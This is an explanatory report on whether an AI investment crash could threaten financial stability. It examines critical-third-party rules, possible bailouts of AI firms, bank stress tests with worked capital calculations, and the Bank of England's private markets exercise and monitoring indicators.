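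Service failures and price falls can happen separately. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted thousands of websites and apps, including those of some British banks, but Amazon's shares rose that day. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in January 2025, but this did not stop its customers' chips from working. Planning for a cloud failure may therefore not help a supervisor prepare for a crash in AI shares.

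### The UK's critical third parties

The UK and the EU have gone furthest in making operational dependence a legal category. A 2023 UK law lets the Treasury designate a supplier to the financial sector as a critical third party if its failure could threaten UK financial stability. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set rules for the supplier, demand information from it and investigate it (HM Treasury, 2024).

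The rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury made its first four designations only on 13 July 2026, naming local units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the delay, according to Arab News' *Central banks face AI-driven systemic risk*. Meta is the only hyperscaler missing, which makes sense because it doesn't run a large cloud business for banks. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

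OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are not among the nine designated firms. Some of the AI models that banks use run on those firms' clouds, so the regime may indirectly cover part of the service. The government expects the list to stay short, though the law sets no maximum.

The designated firms must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed, particularly during major incidents. Oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The regime does not set capital requirements for Microsoft or limit how much Oracle may borrow. Banks remain responsible for choosing their suppliers and planning for a supplier's failure.

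The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. EU regulators have designated 19 providers as critical to the financial sector, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*.

### Which firms could fail?

The companies whose failure would do the most harm are mostly the least likely to fail.

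| | Hyperscalers | AI developers | Specialist data-centre firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | CoreWeave, Nebius |
| How they pay for growth | Profits from older businesses, plus bonds | Sales, plus new money from investors | Loans backed by chips and customer contracts |
| Likely response if funding dries up | Build less | Buy less computing, or sell the company | Renegotiate debts, or default |
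| Who loses first | Shareholders and suppliers | Investors, and firms that built for them | Shareholders, then lenders |

Alphabet could stop building data centres tomorrow and still earn money from advertising. Hyperscalers like Alphabet can cut spending to avoid default, so their systemic importance comes more from the harm those cuts would do to their suppliers than from the risk that they default.

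AI developers have less room to cut spending because they need computing to serve customers and train the next model. If OpenAI's whole $852 billion valuation disappeared, investors would lose about as much as they would if a $60 trillion S&P 500 fell by 1.4%, which is an ordinary bad day for the market. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) similarly argues that lower valuations of private AI companies might do limited direct damage to the financial system but could hurt hiring, supplier contracts and demand from start-ups.

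Supplier contracts are the main concern. According to press reports, Oracle agreed in 2025 to provide OpenAI with about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years. Oracle has to build much of that capacity first, and it is the most indebted of the hyperscalers relative to its size. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe its own lenders and landlords. Oracle therefore has some of the weaknesses of a specialist firm, despite its profitable software business.

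A specialist data-centre firm could fail much sooner than the largest technology firms. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt in November 2026 implied about a one in five chance of default within a year. Such a failure would hurt the firm's lenders and probably make borrowing harder for similar firms. But a richer company could buy its chips and buildings if it still wanted more computing.

### Would a government rescue an AI company?

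A company is too big to fail if its government would rather rescue it than accept the damage from its collapse. The phrase caught on after US regulators rescued Continental Illinois, a large bank, in 1984. Lenders charge a company less interest if they expect a rescue, which encourages it to borrow more. Some commentators think technology firms are now too big to fail, as banks are. Soyantar, an investment banker, argues in the opinion article *The Rise of Tech Companies and Global Financial Stability Risks* (2025) that systemic risk has moved from banks to Big Tech.

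The article appeared days after a dispute over OpenAI. On 5 November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that a government "backstop" could help finance AI chips by making loans cheaper and letting companies borrow a larger share of the cost. After an outcry, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its commitments and that her wording had been unclear. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that the US had at least five major AI developers and that others would replace any that failed.

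OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should be allowed to fail if it got things wrong. He put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, when its annualised revenue was about $20 billion. But he supported public help for building chip factories in the US. In a letter to the White House the previous month, OpenAI had also asked for a wider tax credit that would cover AI data centres, and for grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain.

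A loan guarantee is closer to a bailout than it sounds. Suppose a developer borrows $90 billion for chips and has a 20% chance of defaulting, and lenders would recover half of the loan if it did. The expected loss is 20% × 50% × $90 billion = $9 billion. A guarantee moves that expected loss from lenders to taxpayers on the day the government signs it, even if the developer never defaults. If the developer does default, taxpayers pay $45 billion.

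Today's borrowing costs are evidence against the idea that AI firms are already too big to fail. If lenders expected the federal government to rescue CoreWeave, insuring its debt would be much cheaper. The evidence is weaker for the hyperscalers, because they are profitable enough to borrow cheaply whether or not lenders expect a rescue.

Still, a government can rescue a company that has no legal designation as systemic. The US put about $80 billion into its car industry during the 2008 crisis to protect jobs and suppliers. In August 2025 it took a stake of almost 10% in Intel, a struggling chipmaker that it considered important to national security. A large AI developer with military customers might seek help on similar grounds, and politicians who had promised never to provide it may change their minds in a crisis.

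Sacks's argument about substitutes is strong if one developer fails because of a lawsuit or bad management. Its customers could move to a rival, which would probably want its staff and data centres too. Kerbl likewise notes that the number of AI developers is large and growing. But the argument doesn't work if the developer fails because customers won't pay enough for AI. Its rivals would then be short of money as well, and nobody would want the empty data centres, so having five competing developers would do little to protect lenders.

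## How do today's stress tests work, and do they already capture an AI crash?

Supervisors cannot limit what AI companies borrow, but the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the European Banking Authority run regular stress tests to check whether the banks that lend to those companies would survive a crash. None of their latest tests started with a fall in AI shares. The tests may still cover most of the damage, because a bank that can survive a deep general recession can probably survive one that starts with AI.

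### From a scenario to a capital ratio

In a bank stress test, the supervisor sets paths for variables such as output, unemployment, house prices, share prices and the corporate bond spread, which is the extra yield on company bonds over government bonds. Models then estimate the bank's income and its losses on loans and trading positions under those paths.

The outcome is the bank's common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio in each quarter. This ratio is the bank's highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Risk weighting usually counts government bonds at zero, most mortgages at half their value, and most business loans in full.

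This example uses a hypothetical bank with $100 billion of assets. The loan loss rates below are the averages in the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), and the other figures are made up.

| Asset | Amount, $ billion | Risk-weighted amount | Loss rate over nine quarters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 40 | 20 | 1.5% | 0.60 |
| Business loans | 30 | 30 | 9.0% | 2.70 |
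| Commercial property loans | 10 | 10 | 8.8% | 0.88 |
| Credit cards | 5 | 5 | 17.1% | 0.86 |
| Trading positions | 5 | 5 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Government bonds and cash | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | | 5.54 |

The bank starts with $8.4 billion of CET1 capital, or 12% of its risk-weighted assets. Before losses, it earns $3 billion over the nine quarters, or 3% of its assets, which is the average in the Federal Reserve's test. This income arrives evenly, but the losses come early because the trading loss hits in the first quarter and accounting rules make the bank set money aside for bad loans before most borrowers have defaulted.

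| $ billion, running total | Start | After 1 quarter | After 4 quarters | After 9 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income before losses | 0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Loan losses | 0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Trading losses | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CET1 capital | 8.4 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| CET1 ratio | 12.0% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 8.4% |

The ratio is lowest after four quarters, at 7.4%. American banks must keep at least 4.5%, so this one passes. The example ignores tax.

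In the US the low point also helps to set how much capital the bank must hold in normal times. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula for this stress capital buffer:

buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (largest projected fall in the CET1 ratio + four quarters of dividends)

The example bank's ratio falls by 4.6 points. If its yearly dividends lower it by another 0.5 points, its buffer is 5.1% and its total requirement is 4.5% + 5.1% = 9.6%. The eight globally systemically important American banks also have to meet a surcharge.

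If $2.1 billion of the bank's business loans had gone to AI companies and lost 50% of their value instead of 9%, the bank would lose another $0.9 billion and its lowest ratio would be 6.2%. Those loans would equal a quarter of its capital, roughly the average share that large American banks had committed to AI-related industries in late 2025. The bank would need about $5 billion of such loans, or 60% of its capital, to fall to the 4.5% minimum. An average bank therefore passes with or without an AI crash in the scenario, but a bank that specialised in AI lending might not.

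### The Federal Reserve's 2026 test

The Federal Reserve tests the largest banks every year and most banks with $100 billion to $250 billion of assets every other year. The 2026 test covered 32 banks, up from 22 in 2025. Its severe scenario had a larger fall in share prices than the 2025 scenario but a shallower recession (Federal Reserve, 2026).

| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in US share prices | 50% | 58% |
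| Peak spread on BBB bonds, the lowest investment grade | 5.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in US GDP | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in the ten-year government bond yield | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |

In the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), share prices fall about 39% in the first quarter, which is two-thirds of their total decline. They reach their lowest point two quarters later and are still almost a fifth below their starting level three years after the crash began. The VIX, an index of how much volatility investors expect, peaks at 72.

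Banks with large trading businesses face two extra shocks. Eight must revalue their trading positions after a sudden jump in market prices. Those eight and two others must absorb the default of the trading partner whose failure would cost them most, a shock that resembles the Archegos collapse.

| Combined result for the 32 banks over nine quarters | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Income before losses | 719 |
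| Loan losses | 625 |
| Trading and counterparty losses | 37 |
| Losses on private equity stakes, loans carried at market value and similar items | 39 |
| Losses on securities | 7 |

The banks would have about $708 billion in losses, which their income would roughly cover. Their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% in the fourth quarter and then recover to 12.7%. Trading losses would be about 5% of the total, so the crash in share prices would harm the banks mostly through the recession that follows.

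Some banks are weaker than the combined ratio suggests. First Citizens' ratio falls 4.5 points to 6.7%, the lowest of any bank in the test. First Citizens bought Silicon Valley Bank after it collapsed in 2023, acquiring its business of lending to technology start-ups and their investors. The published results do not show how much of the fall comes from those loans, but a technology crash would probably hurt First Citizens more than a general recession of the same depth.

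The banks' capital ratio is projected to fall by 1.6 points, the smallest fall since the US introduced the stress capital buffer in 2020, according to the Levy Economics Institute. In 2024 the projected fall was 2.8 points. The fall shrank because high interest rates had raised the banks' recent income, and the Federal Reserve's models carried this higher income into the hypothetical recession. Lending has not become safer, and projected loan losses rose in 2026, partly because banks had increased their lending by around 10% in a year.

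The 2026 stress test results did not change how much capital banks must hold, because the Federal Reserve Board voted in February to keep existing buffers in place until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models.

### Was it a test of an AI bubble?

The Federal Reserve did not describe the crash in its stress test scenario as an AI crash, though press headlines did. In its scenario document, it attributes the crash to an "abrupt decline in risk appetite" and does not mention AI. In the results, the Federal Reserve (2026) describes a global recession with particular stress in property and corporate debt.

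The scenario draws heavily on the 2008 crisis. The Federal Reserve set the fall in long-term government bond yields close to that of 2007 to 2009, and it based the foreign recessions on the same period. An AI crash would probably spread differently. In the scenario, the economies of the euro area, Britain and Japan each shrink by more than 6%, while developing Asia, a group that includes Taiwan and South Korea, only slows down. Those two countries sell many of the chips that AI companies use and would be among the first to lose orders if the companies stopped building. China and India make up most of the group's output, so a collapse in Taiwan might hardly affect the group's average.

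The AI boom made the test harsher because the Federal Reserve's guide for share prices uses a formula that sets a larger fall in the scenario when the market has recently risen more. US shares had risen by 16% during 2025 and 41% over two years, largely because of AI companies. The scenario's 58% fall is large enough to include a severe AI crash. For example, if AI companies make up half the index, an 80% fall in their shares and a 36% fall in all others would lower the index by 58%.

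One weakness of the formula is that it responds to share prices but not to debt. If share prices end a year little changed, the next scenario will include a smaller fall, even if AI companies have borrowed another trillion dollars that year. The autumn sell-off could therefore make the 2027 test's fall in share prices smaller than it would have been in early October, if the Federal Reserve keeps the same rule and updates the final scenario with new data, as it did in 2026. The Fed can still partly offset this by choosing a high corporate bond spread within a set range.

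The Federal Reserve Board voted 6–1 on 30 September 2026 to seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average test results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It also invited comments on the next scenarios. The annual comment periods let outsiders ask for an AI crash scenario, but they also let banks ask for milder assumptions.

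The Federal Reserve will begin averaging two years of stress test results with the 2028 test. If adding an AI shock raised the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio from 3 percentage points to 5, the bank's buffer would rise by only 1 point in the first year. The Levy Economics Institute objects that capital requirements would then lag behind the risk they are meant to cover. For now, while projected falls are shrinking, averaging would be slightly stricter than using the latest result.

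### The British and European tests

The Bank of England's 2025 test covered the seven largest British banks and building societies. In the scenario, a global supply shock pushed inflation to 10% and the Bank's interest rate to 8%. UK GDP fell by 5%, unemployment reached 8.5% and house prices fell by 28%. In 2024 the Bank used its own models to test banks against two severe recessions, one with rising interest rates and one with falling rates.

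The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, runs its stress test every two years. The latest, in 2025, covered 64 banks that hold about three-quarters of the EU's banking assets. In its scenario, geopolitical tension and trade barriers reduce EU output by 6.3% over three years, and the banks lose €547 billion.

| Test | What starts the crisis | CET1 ratio at the start | Ratio after the stress |
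|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, 2026 | Investors lose their appetite for risk | 12.8% | 11.2% |
| Bank of England, 2025 | Supply shock and high interest rates | 14.5% | 11.0% |
| European Banking Authority, 2025 | Geopolitical tension and trade barriers | almost 16% | about 12% |

The smaller American fall does not mean that American banks are safer, because each authority makes its own assumptions about banks' income in a recession, and small changes to those assumptions have large effects on the result.

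The Bank of England's AI-correction scenario is milder than these tests. Its effect on UK GDP is less than half the fall in the 2025 test. The difference may be even larger, because economists usually measure such effects against the growth they would otherwise expect, and if the Bank measured it this way, the economy would barely shrink. The scenario is also milder than the Federal Reserve's on nearly every measure the two share.

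| | Bank of England's AI-correction scenario | Federal Reserve's 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in US shares | 45% over six quarters | 58% over three quarters |
| Rise in corporate bond spreads | 3.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Effect on UK output | 2.2 points lower | 6.3% fall |
| Dollar | Weakens persistently | Rises by about 15% against the pound |

The Bank relied on its earlier tests when it judged that British banks could withstand an AI correction. That inference is reasonable for the banking system as a whole, since most loans go bad when people lose their jobs and companies lose their customers, whatever started the recession. It is weaker for any single bank, because one that has lent mostly to data centres and software companies could lose more in a mild recession that begins with AI than in a deep one that begins with energy prices.

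The AI scenario is harsher for some investors on only one measure, the dollar, because a weaker dollar adds to British investors' losses on American shares.

### What the tests leave out

A gap in a test would change the result only if the missed losses were large enough to use up the banks' spare capital. At the low point of the Federal Reserve's test, the 32 banks' combined capital ratio is 6.7 percentage points above the 4.5% minimum. They have $12.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets, so they could lose about another $840 billion before reaching that minimum. In practice they could absorb less, because depositors and lenders would probably pull their money from a bank well before its ratio fell that far.

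Companies that seem unrelated in an ordinary recession could fail together in an AI crash. People keep paying for electricity when they lose their jobs, so banks treat power companies as safe borrowers. But a power company that built plants for data centres could lose its main customers in the same month that a chipmaker lost its orders and a private credit fund stopped receiving rent on a data centre. Supervisors' models would not capture this if they based losses only on output, unemployment and bond spreads. The models also account for how risky each bank's loans are, which is why projected loss rates on business loans ranged from 3.4% at one bank to 48.5% at another.

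In November 2026 the Federal Reserve estimated American banks' AI exposure at nearly $1 trillion. If the 32 banks held all of it and lost 30% of it on top of the losses in the test, the extra $300 billion loss would lower their combined capital ratio to about 8.8% at its lowest point, instead of 11.2%. The missing correlation therefore makes the result for the banking system less accurate without reversing it, but it could reverse the result for a single bank. First Citizens, for example, would reach the minimum after further losses equal to 2.2% of its risk-weighted assets.

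**Indirect exposures.** Banks' reports do not show how much of their lending to private credit funds ends up in data centres. The Federal Reserve's results put most loans to these funds in a category called "other loans", which has a projected loss rate of 3.8%, compared with 9% for business loans. The lower rate makes sense if the funds' own investors take the first losses. If they did not, and the whole category lost 9%, banks would lose about $145 billion more and their lowest capital ratio would fall by a further 1.1 percentage points. That estimate is too high because the category also includes many loans unrelated to funds. This gap, too, affects the precision of the combined result more than its size, but supervisors cannot rule out unexpectedly large losses at an individual bank until they know what the funds own.

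The test also uses old data, with loan balances from the end of 2025 and trading positions from 17 October 2025. Hedge funds' borrowing from prime brokers rose to a record by mid-2026, so newer data would probably show larger trading losses. But the banks would lose only 0.6 points of capital even if their trading and counterparty losses tripled.

The tests already capture some second-round effects. If forced selling by hedge funds and leveraged ETFs turns a 40% fall in share prices into a 58% fall, a scenario with a 58% fall includes the extra damage. But the Federal Reserve assumes that a bank's assets stay roughly the same size through the crisis, while real banks often lend less when they lose capital. If the 32 banks tried to raise their combined capital ratio from 11.2% back to 12.8% immediately by shrinking, they would have to cut their risk-weighted assets by an eighth, or almost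 $1.6 trillion. Companies that could not refinance would fail, and the banks would lose money on loans that had looked sound.

The test also assumes that only one of each bank's trading partners fails. Suppose a bank would lose $2 billion on its largest hedge fund client and $1.5 billion on each of four others. If all five own the same chip shares, they may fail in the same week and cost the bank $8 billion, but the test counts only $2 billion. If this happened at many banks while they were cutting their lending, several could fail, so second-round effects could change the result. How likely that is depends on whether the scenario's recession is already severe enough to include those effects. It probably includes some of them, because its 10% unemployment rate equals the peak after 2008, when banks cut lending sharply.

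Bank stress tests cover only banks, but American companies raise most of their debt from bond investors and funds, and AI companies rely on these lenders more than most. All 32 tested banks could pass while private credit funds stopped lending, insurers sold bonds and hedge funds dumped government debt. Leaving out non-banks would do little to change the banks' scores. But while a pass is good evidence that banks could keep lending, it is poor evidence that companies could still borrow. The Bank of England has begun to fill this gap with system-wide exercises that include funds and insurers.

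**The lack of a government bond shock** is the gap most likely to change the result, at least in the US. In the Federal Reserve's scenario, its short-term interest rate falls from 3.7% to 0.1% and long-term yields fall too, so the bonds that banks own gain value. These gains add about $43 billion to the capital of the banks that have to count them. In late 2026, traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates, so it was more plausible that yields would rise and the bonds would lose value.

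If an AI crash coincided with rising yields, the example bank would lose money on its safest assets. Suppose its $10 billion of government bonds and cash were all in bonds that lose 10% of their value when yields rise by 2 percentage points. The bank would lose $1 billion. If it had to count that loss, its lowest ratio would fall from 7.4% to 6.0%. But many American banks do not have to count such losses until they sell the bonds, so the official ratio might stay at 7.4% while depositors worried about the ratio with the losses included. Silicon Valley Bank failed in a similar way. Higher rates had reduced the value of its bonds, and it had to sell some at a loss shortly before its depositors ran.

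The Levy Economics Institute makes a wider version of this criticism, arguing that the test counts the extra income that banks earn from high interest rates but not most of the losses on their bonds, and that it leaves out a recession in which inflation keeps rates high. The Federal Reserve's 2026 shock to trading positions did assume persistent inflation and rising yields, but it applies only to eight banks' trading positions and to the ten banks' largest trading partners. The rest of the test assumes that yields fall, so no bank faces higher yields on its whole balance sheet.

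British banks passed a tougher test in 2025, when the Bank of England combined a deep recession with an 8% interest rate. That test covers much of what an AI crash with high inflation would do to them, but it did not include a sudden breakdown in government bond trading. In July 2026 the Bank said it was particularly concerned that several weaknesses, including high share prices, government debt and risky lending, could cause trouble at once, and that this had become more likely since December. Its AI-correction scenario assumed that government bond markets would keep working well, so neither exercise shows whether British banks could cope if those markets broke down.

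## What monitoring and testing of AI-linked assets has been proposed or begun?

An "AI stress test" can mean a test of what lenders and investors would lose if AI-linked assets fell sharply in value, or a test of what could go wrong when financial firms, or the criminals who attack them, use AI. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests, mainly out of concern about the use of AI in finance. The Bank also plans an operational exercise for 2027, which concerns whether services keep running rather than losses from falling share prices.

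A supervisor testing trading agents needs to know how firms' software reacts to news and to other software. Tests of price and credit risk require information on who owns AI-linked assets, who lent against them and on what terms. These risks can combine, since automated traders might all sell chip shares at once.

The closest thing to a system-wide test of price and credit risk from AI-linked assets is a Bank of England exercise on private markets, in which AI is one part of a larger crisis.

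### The private markets exercise

The Bank of England launched its second system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES) in December 2025. It covers private credit and private equity. Private equity funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money. According to the Bank, UK companies owned by these funds employ more than two million people and owe up to 15% of all UK corporate debt. More than 80% of their debt comes from private credit, high-yield bonds and leveraged loans, which are tradable loans to heavily indebted companies.

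Forty-six firms volunteered to take part:

- 17 managers of private equity and private credit funds, including Apollo, Blackstone and KKR
- 11 banks, including Barclays, HSBC and JP Morgan
- 12 pension funds, insurers and other long-term investors
- 6 managers of high-yield bonds and leveraged loans

The Bank of England began by collecting data, because nobody had a full picture of these markets. In July 2026 it reported that the 17 fund managers had investments in more than 520 UK companies with combined revenue of over £230 billion. The median company owed about six times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

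Companies with that much debt have little room for a fall in earnings. For example, a software company with close to typical proportions might have revenue of £60 million, earnings of £10 million and debt of £60 million. In the Bank's scenario, technology companies lose 20% of their revenue, which would reduce this company's revenue to £48 million. Even if it cut its costs by 15%, its earnings would fall to £5.5 million.

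| Interest rate on the debt | Yearly interest | Left over from £5.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | £5.4 million | £0.1 million |
| 12% | £7.2 million | −£1.7 million |
| 18%, the scenario's peak for risky borrowers | £10.8 million | −£5.3 million |

Few companies would face the highest rate straight away, because only about 5% of the private credit debt falls due by the end of 2027. Half does by 2030. This is a good reason to run the scenario over five years, since a test lasting days or weeks would end before most borrowers needed a new loan.

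The data were more reassuring about sudden withdrawals. Funds holding 96% of the private equity investments give investors no right to withdraw early. Just under a quarter of the private credit, by value, is in funds that allow regular withdrawals, usually every three months. About half of the funds seemed to borrow little or nothing against their assets. A slow squeeze on borrowers therefore looks more likely than a run, although the funds that allow withdrawals could still come under strain.

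### The scenario

The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) starts with geopolitical conflict that breaks up world trade. Energy prices jump, and computer hardware parts become scarce. Central banks raise interest rates to fight inflation even though output is falling.

| Year | Markets and economy | Private markets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S&P 500 falls about 35%, UK inflation peaks at 7% | Investors ask for their money back and new funds struggle to launch |
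| 2 | UK GDP is 4% below its starting level, the Bank's interest rate reaches 7% | Large companies default, and some borrowers turn out to have pledged the same asset twice |
| 3 | UK unemployment reaches 7.5%, share prices start to recover | Many loans fall due, and fund managers' credit ratings drop by two notches |
| 4–5 | Growth stays weak, and GDP ends 2% below its starting level | The worst-hit industries' shares are still about 35% down |

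In the second year, a large life insurer outside the UK also loses so much on private assets that people begin to doubt its strength. Participants must decide whether to keep lending to similar firms. They also receive around 200 paths for prices and economic variables, according to the Bank of England.

Lyon (2026), in *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test*, quotes the head of the industry body UK Private Capital, who called the scenario "very severe". Some industry figures described it as worse than the 2008 crisis. Inflation, interest rates and the fall in share prices are worse than in 2008, but UK output falls by less, though it recovers more slowly. The Bank considers the scenario as a whole about as severe as its tests of banks.

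### How AI suffers in it

Technology is among the worst-hit industries. UK technology companies' shares fall by 50% in two years, against 35% for the whole UK market. Investors fear that AI will replace many software products, so software companies with weak defences against competition lose the most value. Hardware makers face parts shortages and weak demand.

Expensive energy and scarce components also raise the cost of using AI and delay developers' new models, so the expected productivity gains arrive late. By the third year, this delay is one reason the economy recovers slowly.

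These assumptions conflict slightly. If AI improves more slowly, the software companies it threatens should have more time to adapt, and their shares might recover. The Bank assumes that investors keep worrying about later disruption anyway. That is plausible for a year or two, and it makes the test harder for lenders, who have put a lot of money into software companies.

Unlike an AI crash, the scenario begins with shocks from war and trade, which hurt AI companies among others. Utilities' revenue and share prices both rise by 5% because energy is expensive. By contrast, when investors doubted the demand for computing in January 2025, shares in American power companies fell further than those of chipmakers. A lender that holds utility debt to balance its technology loans would therefore do well in the Bank's exercise but could lose on both in an AI crash. Exchange rates also stay flat, whereas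 the Bank's AI-correction scenario assumes a weaker dollar.

The scope is an even bigger difference. The exercise leaves out venture capital, commercial property, infrastructure, and loans secured on assets other than ordinary companies. Most data-centre debt, loans against chips, and stakes in AI developers fall into those categories. It also focuses on lending to UK companies, while most AI borrowers are American. Supervisors should learn a lot from it about how private lenders behave under strain, but little about the AI debt those lenders own.

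### Two rounds of answers

In the first round, each participant works out its losses and tells the Bank what it would do. The Bank adds up the answers and checks whether they fit together. It then tells participants what the others did, and they may change their plans in a second round.

Participants' answers may well conflict. For example, a private credit fund might plan to raise cash by having a bank take over its £60 million loan to a company owned by private equity, while the bank plans to stop lending to such companies. Each plan makes sense alone, but they cannot both happen. When the fund learns this, it might extend the loan, sell something else or let the company default, and a default would also cost the company's other lenders money. Participants must also say when they would help, for example by buying cheap assets or putting new money into a struggling company.

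Participation is voluntary. The Bank does not judge whether any single firm is strong enough and will publish only combined results. It promised interim findings after the first round, which was in its final stages in October 2026. The Bank first planned to publish the final report in early 2027 but now expects to publish it in the first half of that year.

Some people wanted the exercise to go faster. In the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes*, Andrew Bailey told Noakes, a member of the House of Lords, that the exercise needed two rounds to detect knock-on effects and that the Bank had to limit the burden on firms.

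### Will the next one be about AI?

The Bank of England was considering turmoil caused by AI as a subject for its next SWES, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report. As of October 2026, the Bank was also considering other subjects and had not made a decision.

It is unclear what kind of AI test the Bank would run. According to the report, officials are concerned about a burst valuation bubble, cyberattacks and AI trading agents that all react the same way. One exercise could combine these, but it would be harder to learn from because participants could not tell whether their losses came from falling prices or failing systems.

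The first SWES took 17 months, from June 2023 to November 2024. If a third started when the present one ends and took as long, its final report would probably appear in late 2028. At the 2026 pace of borrowing, AI debt would look very different by then.

### What system-wide tests add

In May 2026, staff of the French and British central banks wrote a report for the G7 on what they had learned so far from system-wide stress tests. Banque de France and Bank of England's *System-wide stress testing* (2026) argues that testing one industry at a time can miss the losses that firms cause each other. A bank test can show what happens to a bank when shares fall by 58%, but not how far hedge funds would push prices down if several banks cut off the funds' credit on the same day.

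The first British exercise, on UK government and corporate bonds, found that participants overestimated how much new money they could borrow through repo, an error no firm could have found alone. If ten funds each planned to raise £2 billion this way during a crisis, but banks were willing to lend only £12 billion in total, the funds would be £8 billion short and would have to sell assets they had not planned to sell.

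Participants also overestimated how much extra collateral clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers of derivatives, would demand from them, and were too optimistic about one source of cash. The Bank later used the results to support its work on reforming the repo market for UK government bonds, and several firms revised their crisis plans.

System-wide exercises vary a lot in design:

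| Exercise | Who works out the reactions | Shock | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First UK SWES, 2023–24 | Participating firms | Sharp market moves and the default of a mid-sized hedge fund | Ten days |
| Private markets SWES, 2025–27 | Participating firms | Trade conflict, inflation and recession | Five years |
| French exercise, launched October 2025 | Participating firms and an official model | Market moves of one-in-1,000 severity | Ten business days |
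| ECB's MaSTER analysis, 2025 | An official model, using banks' own stress test results | The EU bank stress test scenario | Three years |

French authorities gave no reason for the market shock so that firms would react as they do in a real panic, before anyone knows what is going on. A one-in-1,000 shock over ten business days should occur about once in 40 years. The French exercise was due to end in summer 2026.

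Leaving out the reason for a price fall suits a test of cash and margin calls, but it would not work for AI debt. A bank deciding whether to renew a data-centre loan needs to know whether prices fell because interest rates rose, which the tenant might survive, or because customers stopped paying for AI. The timing would also differ, since hedge funds and leveraged ETFs would sell within days of an AI crash, while data-centre borrowers might take two years to default. The G7 report notes that short-term cash problems and long-term losses need different models and data, so one exercise could hardly cover both well.

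Running models is much quicker than asking firms. The ECB's model of banks, funds and insurers uses data that supervisors already have, and several national central banks have built on it. The MaSTER analysis used the losses banks had calculated for the 2025 EU test and added the reactions of banks and non-banks. The Bank of England used the lessons of its first SWES to build models it can run at any time. Those models cover UK government bonds and sterling corporate bonds, so a version for AI would need to add US shares and data-centre debt.

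The main weakness of many such models is that they assume an outside buyer with plenty of money will take whatever firms sell. They also estimate how far a forced sale lowers the price from sales much smaller than a crash would bring. These flaws might not matter for a single industry's bonds, but for companies that make up half the S&P 500, who would buy is perhaps the most important thing to know. Newer models that the economist David Aikman and co-authors pioneered in 2019 require every sale to have a buyer, but they are much harder to build.

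Foreign firms may not take part in exercises that rely on firms' answers, even if they dominate the market, and firms that volunteer may check their answers less carefully than they would a legally required report. The G7 report therefore favours combining the methods, using models to fill in for missing firms.

### Watching AI finance between tests

In July 2026 the Bank of England set out four things it will watch to judge the risk from AI. The warning signs in the table are illustrative.

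| What the Bank watches | What it wants to know | A possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Can AI companies get the chips, power and buildings they need? | Data centres that wait years for a grid connection |
| Finance | Will lenders and investors keep paying for construction? | A new bond that few investors want |
| Capabilities | Can AI do long tasks reliably, quickly and cheaply? | New models that barely improve |
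| Adoption | Do businesses and households use AI and pay for it? | Flat revenue at AI developers |

It is useful to track AI capabilities and adoption separately because they can move at different speeds. METR, a research organisation, estimated by mid-2026 that the best models had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take an expert 16 hours. In November, it raised the estimate to up to 27 hours for the best public models, using a newer set of tasks. Yet OpenAI's revenue reportedly did not grow that autumn, a reason for concern that a lender looking only at capabilities would have missed.

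The Bank has not set thresholds at which it would act on any of these indicators. It plans instead to include AI in its regular assessments of banks, funds and markets. Some lenders already consider how AI might affect a borrower's business before approving a loan.

Supervisors also have better information about hedge funds. The Bank now combines records of derivatives, repo loans and margin loans to add up what one fund has borrowed from several banks, a total that none of Archegos's banks could calculate. Staff look for funds that own both shares and UK government bonds, and ask their managers how large a loss would make them start selling. The records show that UK banks' margin lending against shares has grown alongside their share derivatives with hedge funds.

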